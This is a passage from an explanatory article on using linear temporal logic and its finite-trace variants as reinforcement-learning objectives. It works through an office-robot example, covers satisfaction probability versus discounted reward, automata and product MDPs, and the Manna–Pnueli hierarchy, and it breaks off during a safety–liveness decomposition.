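# Linear temporal logic and its finite-trace variants as objectives for reinforcement learning

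## What does a temporal-logic formula say about an agent's behaviour?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how events unfold over time, such as "the door stays locked until someone enters the code" or "the machine keeps returning to its charger". Amir Pnueli introduced it to computing in 1977 as a tool for proving programs correct. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act, usually to maximize a numerical reward. A growing number of researchers combine the two by writing the task as a temporal-logic formula, which the agent learns to make true. Some use LTL itself, while others use variants that handle episodes that end, describe the past, or give distant events less weight.

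### The agent and its environment

An agent is whatever makes the decisions, for example the control software of a robot. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance. The standard model of this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states and, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

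A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Shao's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025), defines it as a function from the sequence of states so far to a probability distribution over the next action. A policy is memoryless if that distribution depends only on the current state.

Reinforcement learning normally adds a reward, a number r that the agent receives at each step. The agent's aim is then to find the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

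J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here E is the average over all the runs that π can produce, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of the same reward now. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite, but it also makes the agent favour early rewards. Shao notes that tasks with a fixed last step don't need discounting and so can avoid this preference.

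### Propositions, labels and traces

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, give the example of an agent that should earn a reward for delivering coffee, but only if someone has asked for it. Suppose that the agent is a delivery robot in an office, and that four facts about each step matter:

- request: someone asks for coffee at this step
- coffee: the robot hands over a cup at this step
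- wet: the robot is on a wet patch of floor
- dock: the robot is at its charging dock

These are atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current step. A labelling function L connects them to the MDP by mapping each state to the set of propositions that are true in it. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the labelling function as a set of event detectors. For example, the robot's position and a floor map determine whether wet and dock are true, and a button on someone's desk could determine whether request is true. Since L depends only on the state, the state has to include whatever is needed to evaluate the propositions, such as whether the robot has just handed over a cup.

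Four propositions give 16 possible sets. If the dock stands on dry floor, the four sets that contain both wet and dock cannot occur, and 12 remain. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) calls the collection of permitted sets the alphabet.

A run of the robot is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its trace is the sequence of label sets L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂) and so on. Here is a trace in which the robot leaves its dock, someone asks for coffee, and the robot crosses a puddle on the way to deliver it:

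{dock}, {request}, { }, {wet}, {coffee}, {dock}, {dock}, {dock}, …

The dots matter, because LTL formulas describe infinite traces. An environment in which a run can get stuck needs a convention to fit this. Shao lets any state with no available action loop back to itself, so that every finite run extends to an infinite one. (The variant LTLf, which uses the same formulas for finite traces, needs no such convention.)

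The truth of a formula depends only on the trace. If the robot spills half the cup in one run and none in another, but the traces are the same, every formula over these four propositions has the same truth value in both runs. It is therefore important to choose the propositions carefully and to write down conditions that a human listener would take for granted. Cloete and colleagues report anecdotally that it is often hard to write an LTL formula that matches the intended outcome, which they attribute to the constraints and edge cases that natural language leaves implicit.

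### The syntax of LTL and its truth conditions

An LTL formula has one of six forms, where p is an atomic proposition and φ and ψ are themselves LTL formulas:

φ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

The symbol ⊤ is the formula that is always true, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The temporal operators are X ("next") and U ("until"). The other operators are abbreviations. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) have their usual definitions from ¬ and ∧. "Eventually" is F φ = ⊤ U φ, and "always" is G φ = ¬F¬φ, meaning that φ never fails.

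For the truth conditions, let w be an infinite trace and let w[j…] be what remains of w after removing its first j sets. Then:

- p is true on w if p belongs to the first set of w.
- ¬φ is true on w if φ is false on w, and φ ∧ ψ is true on w if both parts are.
- X φ is true on w if φ is true on w[1…].
- φ U ψ is true on w if there is some j ≥ 0 such that ψ is true on w[j…] and φ is true on w[i…] for every i from 0 up to but not including j.
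- F φ is true on w if φ is true on w[j…] for some j ≥ 0.
- G φ is true on w if φ is true on w[j…] for every j ≥ 0.

Because j can be 0, the present counts as part of the future, so F coffee is true at the step where the robot hands over the cup. The formula φ U ψ is false if ψ never becomes true, even if φ holds forever. When ψ does become true, φ does not have to hold at that step, only at the steps before it.

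The formula G(request → F coffee) means "whenever someone asks for coffee, the robot eventually delivers some". We can evaluate it on the trace above from the inside out. The robot delivers coffee at step 4 and never again, so F coffee is true at steps 0 to 4 and false from step 5 onwards. The implication request → F coffee is false only at a step where request is true and F coffee is false. The only request comes at step 1, where F coffee is true. At every other step, including the infinitely many after step 5, the implication is true because there is no request. The implication is therefore true at every step, which makes the G formula true on the trace.

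The formula ¬wet U coffee means "the robot stays off wet floor until it delivers coffee". The definition requires a step j at which coffee is true, and the only such step is 4. It also requires ¬wet at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3. The robot is in the puddle at step 3, so the formula is false. It would have been true if the robot had instead crossed the puddle on its way back to the dock, or if the only wet floor had been where it handed over the cup.

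An until formula can also be evaluated one step at a time. φ U ψ is true at a step exactly when ψ is true there, or when φ is true there and φ U ψ is true at the next step. We can use this rule to fill in the last column of the table below from the bottom up. The formula is false from step 5 onwards because there is no more coffee. It is true at step 4, where there is coffee, and false at step 3, where there is no coffee and the floor is wet. At steps 2, 1 and 0 there is no coffee and the formula is false at the following step, so it is false at these steps too.

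| Step | True propositions | F coffee | request → F coffee | ¬wet U coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dock | true | true | false |
| 1 | request | true | true | false |
| 2 | none | true | true | false |
| 3 | wet | true | true | false |
| 4 | coffee | true | true | true |
| 5 onwards | dock | false | true | false |

The value of a formula on the whole trace is its value at step 0.

G(request → F coffee) rules out little. One cup is enough for any number of earlier requests, and a run in which nobody ever asks satisfies the formula whatever the robot does. The formula also allows the robot to hand out cups to people who never asked, which is the behaviour that Bacchus and colleagues wanted to leave unrewarded. Excluding that behaviour takes a further formula. One simple candidate is ¬coffee U request, "no coffee before the first request", which is true on the trace above with j = 1 but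 false on any run in which no request ever comes.

### The objective

Since the environment moves partly by chance, a single policy produces many possible runs. Some of them satisfy the formula and others do not. The satisfaction probability of φ under a policy π is the probability that a run of π has a trace on which φ is true:

P(π ⊨ φ) = E[ 1 if the trace of the run satisfies φ, and 0 otherwise ]

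The learning problem is to find a policy that maximises this number. Cloete and colleagues state the objective this way, and so does *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from formal specifications.

*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) lists satisfaction probability and expected discounted return as separate objectives, and the two can rank policies differently. Suppose the task is F coffee and the robot has two routes. The short one takes 2 steps, but with probability 0.2 the robot falls down a stairwell and never delivers the coffee. The long one takes 12 steps and always succeeds. The satisfaction probabilities are 0.8 and 1, so the long route is better under that objective. Now suppose the objective is expected discounted return, with a reward of 1 on delivery and a discount factor γ of 0.9. The short route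 is worth 0.8 × 0.9² ≈ 0.65 and the long one 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28, so the short route is better. The two objectives agree in this example only when γ exceeds roughly 0.978. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, observe that a reward function has to express the value of behaviour through the discounted expected number of visits to each state. Satisfaction probability instead depends only on whether each run satisfies the formula, so a late delivery counts as much as an early one and a near miss counts as a failure.

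### Automata and the product MDP

To act well on a formula, the robot may have to remember something, such as whether anyone is still waiting for coffee. This memory is usually supplied by an automaton. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many memory states, including a starting state and some accepting states. At each step, the current memory state and the set of true propositions determine the next memory state, and the DFA accepts a finite trace if it ends in an accepting state. Two memory states are enough for the coffee task, "nobody waiting" and "someone waiting". The product MDP pairs the state of the environment with the memory state of the automaton, as in "in the corridor, someone waiting". A policy that looks only at this pair needs no other memory, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods apply. Infinite traces have no final state, so they need a relative of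 the DFA called a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often. Cloete and colleagues use Büchi automata without building the product explicitly; their software updates the memory state as the agent moves. The main worry is the size of the automaton. According to *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), translating a formula into another common type, the deterministic Rabin automaton, can cause a doubly exponential blow-up, which generally makes the product MDP larger as well.

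### Where the logic came from

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, dealt with programs that are meant to run forever, such as operating systems. The classical approach to correctness, which checked the output of programs that terminate, does not fit them because they have no final output. Instead, one wants to prove that the system eventually grants every request. Pnueli expressed this as G(p → Fq), which is the robot's coffee formula with different propositions. He adapted the logic from a system of tense logic in a book by the philosophers Nicholas Rescher and Alasdair Urquhart, but he counted the present as part of the future and dropped the operators for the past because he did not need them. His framework covered any system that evolves in discrete steps, and his examples include robot-driving programs.

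The 1977 logic was smaller than the LTL defined above. It had F and G, each definable from the other, but not X or U. Leslie Lamport's *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991) describes it as simple and elegant but too weak to describe programs completely, and mentions "next", "until" and "since" among the operators that later logics added.

Researchers in automated planning, where a program works out its actions in advance, adopted temporal logic to express goals about the whole course of events and not only its end, such as keeping a borrowed tool clean until it is returned. Bacchus and colleagues brought the idea to MDPs by attaching rewards to temporal formulas. These rewards were non-Markovian, meaning that they could depend on the history as well as the current state and action. Standard solution methods do not work on such problems, so their algorithm labels each state with a summary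 of the relevant history. The result is an ordinary MDP, and the construction is a forerunner of the product MDP. Their formulas described the past because, they argued, an agent should earn rewards for what has actually happened.

In reinforcement learning, Littman and colleagues proposed temporal logic in 2017 as a layer between the behaviour a designer wants and the reward function a learning algorithm needs. They changed the logic because they found that in some environments no finite amount of experience is enough to learn to satisfy a plain LTL formula. Much of the later work translated one formula into one automaton and trained a policy for that formula alone. Since about 2021, other researchers have trained single policies that take the formula as an input and can attempt formulas not seen in training. Cloete and colleagues apply this second approach to robot arms, four-legged robots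 and groups of drones. In the hardest of their simulated environments, they report success rates of 75 to 97 per cent with their additions, compared with close to zero for existing methods.

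## Why state a task as a formula instead of a reward?

Littman and colleagues compare specifying behaviour to programming, with the reward function as the program, the environment as its input, and the learned policy as its output. We want one program to work on every input, but a reward that produces the right behaviour in one environment can produce the wrong behaviour when a single probability changes, as they show with a small example.

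### The penalty that stops working

An agent starts in state s₀ and should reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as a collision with a table. It has two actions:

- a₁ leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal, with certainty.
- a₂ leads through a harmless state to the goal with probability 1 − p. With probability p the agent slips into another bad state and stays there forever.

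The designer wants to maximize the probability of a clean arrival, which is 0 for a₁ and 1 − p for a₂. So a₂ is the right choice whenever p is below 1.

Suppose the designer tries to bring this about with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of r for every step in a bad state, and a discount factor of 0.8. The agent leaves s₀ at step 0, is in the intermediate state at step 1 and reaches the goal at step 2. The expected discounted returns are:

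a₁: 0.64 − 0.8r

a₂: 0.64(1 − p) − pr(0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr

The return of a₂ is the higher one exactly when

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p

At p = 0.1 the inequality requires a penalty r > 0.16. The required penalty rises to 0.48 at p = 0.15 and about 3 at p = 0.19. At p = 0.2 the left side is zero, and above that it is negative for every positive r, so no penalty is large enough. At p = 0.3, the second case that Littman and colleagues consider, the inequality holds only if r is below −0.48, which means rewarding the agent for bumping into things.

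The return depends on the expected discounted number of bad steps. Being stuck forever counts as much as five single bad steps, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Action a₁ therefore incurs one penalty for certain, while a₂ incurs the equivalent of five with probability p. Once 5p reaches 1, raising r hurts a₂ at least as much as a₁. Changing the goal reward doesn't help, because it only rescales the right side of the inequality. For a general discount factor γ the limit is p = 1 − γ, so a penalty can work for fewer values of p as γ increases. With γ = 0.99, no positive penalty works once the chance of slipping reaches 1 per cent.

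The formula for the task is ¬bad U goal. The trace of a₁ begins { }, {bad}, {goal}, and the formula is false on it because bad is true before goal is. A run of a₂ has either a trace beginning { }, { }, {goal}, on which the formula is true, or one that never contains goal, on which it is false. The satisfaction probabilities are 0 and 1 − p, as the designer intended, and nobody has to know p to write the formula. (One sentence in the 2017 paper names a₁ as the action that results from a version of this formula with expiring operators, but the calculation gives a₂.)

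### How far the example goes

The impossibility holds only for rewards that give the same penalty in every bad state. A designer who can set a separate value for each state can avoid it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, some ordinary reward function makes that policy optimal. Here, a penalty of 0.8 in the bad state on the way to the goal and none in the bad state where the agent gets stuck is enough. The return of a₁ is then 0 and that of a₂ is 0.64(1 − p), so a₂ is better for every p below 1.

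This reward is correct for only one map. If the two bad states trade places, so that a₁ passes through the unpenalized one and a slip leads to the penalized one, a₁ has the higher return for every p above 0. The designer had to solve the problem first and then choose numbers that fit the solution. Skalse and Abate consider this way of expressing a task rather trivial. They want the reward to rank all policies correctly, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in complex environments.

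Some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward assigned state by state, even one designed for a single known environment. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, treat a task as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some reward makes exactly those policies optimal. One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If a reward makes both optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two policies that repeat an action are also optimal. Another counterexample is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Whether a step north is acceptable depends on the previous step, which is not part of the state.

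In their experiments, they drew 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, at each setting of a small environment, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward working in all of them, which generalizes the problem with p. But when the environment is fully known, their algorithm finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists. Ordinary rewards therefore work for many tasks, provided that the designer knows the environment.

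### Rewards that depend on the past

The office robot from the previous section should earn a reward for coffee only after a request. Its state records whether somebody is pressing the request button now, but not whether somebody pressed it earlier. Two runs can therefore reach the same state, with the robot handing over a cup, even though only one included a request. A reward that depends only on the current state and action must be the same for both.

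A non-Markovian reward can depend on the agent's whole history, not just its current state and action. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) defines such a reward as a function from finite sequences of states and actions to real numbers. At each step the agent receives the number assigned to its history so far, and the return is the discounted sum of these numbers. There are infinitely many possible histories, so the function can't be written out as a table. Brafman and colleagues instead attach a number to each of a few temporal formulas, and the agent receives that number whenever its history so far satisfies the formula.

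An agent that doesn't know that its reward depends on the past can fail badly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2020) point out that a coffee-making robot with this problem may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty is for making a cup. Suppose, for illustration, that a request is outstanding on 30 per cent of the robot's visits to the kitchen, that a requested cup brings a reward of 1, and that making any cup brings a penalty of 0.2. Ignoring delay, a robot that can't tell the visits apart gains 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 per visit by always making coffee, so it always does. If the penalty is 0.5, the same policy loses 0.2 per visit, so the robot never makes coffee. A robot that remembers requests and makes coffee only when there is one would gain 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 per visit in the first case and 0.3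 × 0.5 = 0.15 in the second.

### The enlarged-state reply

Adding the missing fact to the state can make the reward Markovian. If the robot keeps one bit that is on while a request is waiting, it can get a Markovian reward of 1 for handing over a cup while the bit is on. Bacchus and colleagues proposed this approach in 1996.

Littman and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty example can also be fixed with one bit that records whether the agent has yet entered a bad state. They use the bit to apply the penalty only on the first encounter. If reaching the goal after a bad state still gives a reward of 1, the return of a₂ becomes 0.64(1 − p) − 0.8pr, which exceeds that of a₁ when r > 0.8p/(1 − p). A large enough penalty therefore works for any given p below 1, but no single penalty works for all of them. The dependence on p goes away if the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal with the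 bit still off, and nothing otherwise. The return is then 0 for a₁ and 0.64(1 − p) for a₂.

| Chance of slipping, p | Penalty needed, charged at every bad step | Penalty needed, charged once | Return of a₂ if only a clean arrival pays (a₁ earns 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.16 | above 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 0.19 | above 3.04 | above 0.19 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | none works | above 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | none works | above 7.2 | 0.06 |

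The reward in the last column expresses the formula ¬bad U goal. The bit records the state of the formula's automaton, which can be undecided, failed or succeeded. One bit is enough because the run ends when the agent reaches the goal, so the agent only has to distinguish "undecided" from "failed".

A large class of formulas can be translated into rewards. Brafman and colleagues build a product MDP that combines the original model with one automaton for each reward formula. The agent receives a formula's reward whenever that formula's automaton enters an accepting state. They show that matching runs earn the same rewards in both models, so an optimal policy for the product MDP gives an optimal policy for the original task. If each automaton is as small as possible, the combined memory is also as small as possible.

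So formulas and rewards are not rivals in the way that the penalty example might suggest. Given the right memory, an ordinary reward produces the behaviour. What remains is to find the memory, and Bacchus and colleagues observe that designing a small one by hand takes considerable cleverness. A formula determines it mechanically. A designer can write ¬bad U goal before knowing how many states the environment has, and the automaton built from it is the same for p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. (For formulas about the past, the bits follow from a simple update rule, applied at each step.)

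An agent can also try to learn the memory it needs. Gaon and Brafman start their agent with no memory, store its traces, and fit an automaton that separates those that earned a reward from those that didn't. The automaton's state then becomes part of the agent's state. One version provably converges to an optimal policy if a finite automaton can track how the rewards depend on the history and the agent keeps trying every action. The method suits an agent that receives correct rewards from a source it doesn't understand. It is less useful to a designer who has yet to decide what to reward, because it needs a source that already gives the right reward for each history.

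### What memory does not repair

Memory lets the reward depend on the right events, but a discounted return still favours earlier reward. In the earlier example of the two delivery routes, γ had to exceed about 0.978 for the safe route to be optimal. If the risk of falling on the short route is 1 per cent instead of 20 per cent, γ has to exceed about 0.999. No fixed γ makes the safe route optimal for every level of risk, even though one bit of memory is enough to record whether the coffee has arrived.

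*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) studies how to translate LTL formulas into reward machines, which are finite automata that issue a reward at each step. It proves that for some formulas, no translation that works without knowing the environment's transition probabilities guarantees that policies maximizing the discounted return also maximize the probability of satisfying the formula.

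Replacing the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step removes this obstacle. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates any LTL formula into a reward machine without knowing the transition probabilities. The machine's memory is still essential. In the paper's example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once, and at s₀ it can either stay or drive to the station and back. Every successful run eventually stays at s₀ forever, so under a memoryless reward its long-run average equals the reward for staying there. A car that never visits the station gets the same average, so no memoryless reward can distinguish the two. A reward machine that tracks whether the car has made zero, one or more than one visit can reward it only while the count is one.

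The result requires the machine to read the environment's actual states and actions; earlier work had shown that labels alone are not enough. The learning guarantee also holds only in the limit, with no bound on how much experience the agent needs. The randomly expiring operators in Littman and colleagues' variant of LTL avoid this second problem.

### What the designer still has to supply

Alur and colleagues call a specification abstract if it does not mention the environment's states or actions. LTL formulas are abstract in this sense because the definition takes the propositions and the labelling function as given. In the penalty example, someone has to decide what counts as bad and build a detector for it. If the detector for "collision" misses light scrapes, the agent may scrape the table on every run and still satisfy the formula with probability 1.

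With a formula, the designer doesn't have to weigh a scuffed wall against a late arrival, which Littman and colleagues consider hard to do consistently. They also say that rewards work best when everything that matters is measured in one unit, such as time, money or energy, and a formula would be the clumsier choice for such a task.

Someone still has to write the right formula. "Reward coffee after a request" has at least two readings, and Bacchus and colleagues give a formula for each. In the first, the agent earns a reward for every cup it delivers after a request. In the second, only the first cup after a request counts. If there is a single request at step 1 and the robot delivers cups at steps 4, 7 and 9, it earns three rewards under the first reading and one under the second. A robot trained on the first reading has a reason to keep serving coffee forever after a single request. Both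 formulas are short and look reasonable, and the automaton construction will correctly turn either one into memory and rewards.

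## How do formulas express order, safety, liveness and recurrence?

Formulas that look alike can accept different runs, as the two readings of "reward coffee after a request" do. The table below gives seven common types of goal for the office robot, each with a trace on which the formula is true and one on which it is false. The proposition mail is true when the robot is in the mail room, and desk is true when it is at the front desk. Dots mean that the last set repeats forever.

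| Goal | Formula | True on | False on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G ¬wet | {dock}, {dock}, … | { }, {wet}, { }, … |
| Reaching | F coffee | { }, { }, {coffee}, { }, … | { }, { }, … |
| Reach-avoid | ¬wet U coffee | { }, {coffee}, {wet}, { }, … | {wet}, {coffee}, { }, … |
| Ordered visits | F(mail ∧ XF desk) | {mail}, { }, {desk}, { }, … | {desk}, {mail}, { }, … |
| Response | G(request → F coffee) | {request}, {request}, {coffee}, { }, … | {request}, {coffee}, {request}, { }, … |
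| Recurrence | GF dock | {dock} and { } alternating forever | {dock}, {dock}, { }, … |
| Persistence | FG dock | { }, {wet}, {dock}, … | {dock} and { } alternating forever |

Some standard reinforcement learning test problems fit these patterns directly. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses balancing a pole on a cart as G up, getting a car up a mountain as F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there as FG up.

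### Avoiding and reaching

G ¬wet is true on every run in which the robot never leaves its dock. Formulas that only forbid things often have a trivial solution like this. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) gives an example from programming, in which two processes must never be in a critical section of their code at the same time. If the designer forgets to require that each process eventually enters, a program that never admits either one satisfies the specification.

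F coffee requires the robot to deliver coffee eventually, but it sets no deadline and allows the robot to get wet on the way. The reach-avoid formula ¬wet U coffee requires the robot to stay dry until the delivery. If the robot must stay dry forever, the formula is G ¬wet ∧ F coffee. The trace {coffee}, {wet}, { }, … satisfies the until formula but not the conjunction, because the robot gets wet after the delivery.

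An until formula also requires its right-hand side to happen, which is why ¬coffee U request is false on any run without a request. The weak until operator W removes the requirement:

φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ

The formula ¬coffee W request is true if the robot hands over no coffee before the first request, and also if nobody ever asks and the robot never hands over any. This is usually the better translation of "not before".

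### Visiting places in order

Suppose the robot must collect letters in the mail room and bring them to the front desk. The formula F mail ∧ F desk requires both visits, in any order. Three candidates for the ordered version are F(mail ∧ F desk), F(mail ∧ XF desk) and ¬desk U (mail ∧ ¬desk ∧ F desk). They differ if the areas overlap, for example at a hatch between the mail room and the desk where the labelling function makes both propositions true.

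| Trace | F(mail ∧ F desk) | F(mail ∧ XF desk) | ¬desk U (mail ∧ ¬desk ∧ F desk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {mail}, {desk}, { }, … | true | true | true |
| {mail, desk}, { }, … | true | false | false |
| {mail, desk}, {desk}, { }, … | true | true | false |
| {desk}, {mail}, {desk}, { }, … | true | true | false |
| {desk}, {mail}, { }, … | false | false | false |

A single step at the hatch satisfies F(mail ∧ F desk), because F includes the current step. Adding X requires a visit to the desk at a later step. A robot that stands at the hatch and then takes one step towards the desk still satisfies F(mail ∧ XF desk), as the third row shows. If the two areas cannot overlap, the X makes no difference.

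Both F formulas allow the robot to visit the desk before the mail room. The until formula requires the robot's first visit to the desk to come strictly after a visit to the mail room. That may be more than the designer wants, because walking past the desk empty-handed is usually harmless. Also, if the robot starts at the desk, the until formula is false whatever the robot does next.

### Repeating and settling

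GF dock means that the robot is at its dock infinitely often. It puts no limit on the time between visits, so a robot that docks at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies it. A robot that stays at the dock forever also satisfies it. GF mail ∧ GF desk describes a patrol between two places, whereas GF(mail ∧ desk) requires infinitely many steps at which mail and desk are both true.

Swapping the two letters gives FG dock, which means that from some step on the robot never leaves. Every trace that satisfies FG dock also satisfies GF dock, but a robot that leaves the dock for one step in every thousand satisfies only GF dock. (On finite traces both formulas reduce to the same condition on the last step.)

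### The Manna–Pnueli hierarchy

Manna and Pnueli classify properties by how they depend on the prefixes of a trace. A property here is a set of infinite traces, such as all the traces on which some formula is true. To build one, we choose a set of finite traces, which we can call the good prefixes, and then require one of four things:

- every prefix of the trace is good (a safety property)
- at least one prefix is good (a guarantee property)
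- infinitely many prefixes are good (a recurrence property)
- all but finitely many prefixes are good (a persistence property)

If the good prefixes are those that end at the dock, the four properties are G dock, F dock, GF dock and FG dock. Whether a prefix is good can also depend on everything in it. Suppose a prefix is good if it contains no unanswered request. Then infinitely many prefixes are good exactly when the robot clears its backlog again and again, which is equivalent to G(request → F coffee). Response is therefore a recurrence property, even though its formula begins with G and looks like a safety property.

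Combining these four classes with "and", "or" and "not" gives two more. Obligation properties combine safety and guarantee properties, as in F coffee ∧ G ¬wet. Reactivity properties combine recurrence and persistence properties, as in GF request → GF coffee. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) gives the same definitions. Guarantee is also called "co-safety" (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, 2024).

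The classes are nested, so every safety or guarantee property is also an obligation, and the obligations are exactly the properties that are both recurrence and persistence. Reactivity is the largest class, because every LTL formula is equivalent to a reactivity formula, a theorem that *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) recalls. Negation turns safety into guarantee and recurrence into persistence, and vice versa. For example, ¬G ¬wet is equivalent to F wet, and ¬GF dock is equivalent to FG ¬dock.

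Choosing a class matters even for an ordinary instruction like "respond to requests". Manna and Pnueli list five versions of it, one in each class except safety:

- request → F coffee (guarantee): if someone asks at step 0, coffee eventually comes. Later requests don't count.
- F request → F(coffee ∧ O request) (obligation): if anyone ever asks, the robot delivers at least one cup at or after the first request. The past operator O, "once", is true if its argument is true now or was true earlier.
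- G(request → F coffee) (recurrence): coffee follows every request.
- G(request → FG coffee) (persistence): after any request, the robot eventually reaches a point from which it hands over coffee at every step. This is absurd for coffee but sensible for "after an alarm, shut down and stay off".
- GF request → GF coffee (reactivity): if requests never stop coming, neither does the coffee. The robot may ignore any finite number of requests.

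### What a finite prefix can settle

At any step, an agent has observed only a finite prefix of its trace. A prefix proves a formula if the formula is true on every infinite continuation, and refutes it if the formula is false on every infinite continuation. Every trace that violates a safety property has a prefix that refutes the property, so the violation occurs at a definite step. Likewise, every trace that satisfies a guarantee property has a prefix that proves the property.

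If a property is not a safety property, at least one trace violates it even though no finite prefix of that trace is enough to show the violation. Likewise, if a property is not a guarantee property, at least one trace satisfies it even though no finite prefix of that trace is enough to show that it does.

| Class | Example | Can a prefix prove the example? | Can a prefix refute the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
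| Safety | G ¬wet | never | yes, at the first wet step |
| Guarantee | F coffee | yes, at the first cup | never |
| Obligation | F coffee ∧ G ¬wet | never | yes if the floor is wet, but not if coffee merely fails to come |
| Recurrence | GF dock | never | never |
| Persistence | FG dock | never | never |
| Reactivity | GF request → GF coffee | never | never |

A finite prefix can also refute some guarantee formulas and prove some safety formulas. Spot, a software library that translates formulas into automata, classifies until formulas such as ¬wet U coffee as guarantee properties in *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*. The prefix {wet} refutes this formula. A run in which the robot stays dry and never delivers coffee also violates it, but no prefix of that run refutes it. The formula ¬coffee W request is a safety property that the prefix {request} proves.

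Some properties are both safety and guarantee properties, so a finite prefix of any trace settles whether they hold. Yang and colleagues call them finitary, meaning that they are always settled within a fixed number of steps H. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) notes that these are exactly the properties expressible by formulas with X as the only temporal operator. Adding a deadline makes a reaching goal finitary. For example, "coffee within two steps" is coffee ∨ X coffee ∨ XX coffee, which is settled by step 2. Such formulas can be long, and "the robot stays dry for 100 steps" needs 100 terms. Yang and colleagues prove that finitary formulas are the only PAC-learnable LTL formulas, meaning that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy with high probability from a number of samples that can be bounded in advance, whatever the environment.

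The definitions of proof and refutation quantify over every possible sequence of label sets, including those the environment cannot produce. The robot that fell down the stairwell will never deliver its coffee, but no prefix of its trace refutes F coffee. An agent can conclude from its state that it has failed if it knows that the stairwell has no exit, but it cannot be sure while it is still learning the environment.

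The last three classes look the same in the table, and the obligation example is only slightly easier to tell apart. The classes differ in how the automaton's memory changes. For F coffee ∧ G ¬wet, three memory states are enough: "dry, no coffee yet", "dry, coffee delivered" and "has been wet". The memory can change at most twice, and the formula is true if it settles on "dry, coffee delivered". For GF dock, the memory can switch between "at the dock" and "away" forever. A Büchi automaton handles this by using "at the dock" as its accepting state.

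No deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes FG dock. According to Spot, these automata can recognize recurrence properties but not persistence properties outside that class. At any point, the run so far doesn't show whether the robot's current stay at the dock is its last. Recognizing the formula therefore takes either a nondeterministic automaton or a different acceptance condition, such as passing through "away" only finitely often. Few common formulas cause this difficulty. Of 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues catalogued in 1998, Spot classifies only three as outside the recurrence class.

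### What "liveness" means

In 1977, Leslie Lamport informally described safety as something bad never happening and liveness as something good eventually happening. His description of liveness resembles a guarantee property, but *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines a liveness property as one that every finite prefix can be extended to satisfy.

A formula can be a guarantee property, a liveness property, both, or neither. F coffee is both. GF dock is a liveness property but not a guarantee property, since no prefix proves it. ¬wet U coffee is a guarantee property but not a liveness property, since the prefix {wet} refutes it. G ¬wet is neither.

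Alpern and Schneider defend their definition of liveness by arguing that a prefix with no satisfying continuation would be a "bad thing", so a property with such a prefix must be partly about safety. They also consider a stricter definition, under which putting any finite prefix in front of a satisfying trace must give another satisfying trace. This would exclude the response property G(request → F coffee), which is true of the trace { }, { }, … but false of {request}, { }, { }, ….

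Under their definition, two liveness properties together need not form a liveness property, a consequence the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin objected to. For example, FG dock and FG ¬dock are both liveness properties, because after any prefix the robot can still end up staying at the dock or staying away from it, but no trace satisfies both. A designer who combines several liveness formulas therefore has to check that they are compatible.

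### Splitting a property into safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but Manna and Pnueli give a more elementary construction.

1. Let S be the set of traces none of whose prefixes refutes P. S is a safety property, with the non-refuting prefixes as the good ones, and it contains every trace in P.
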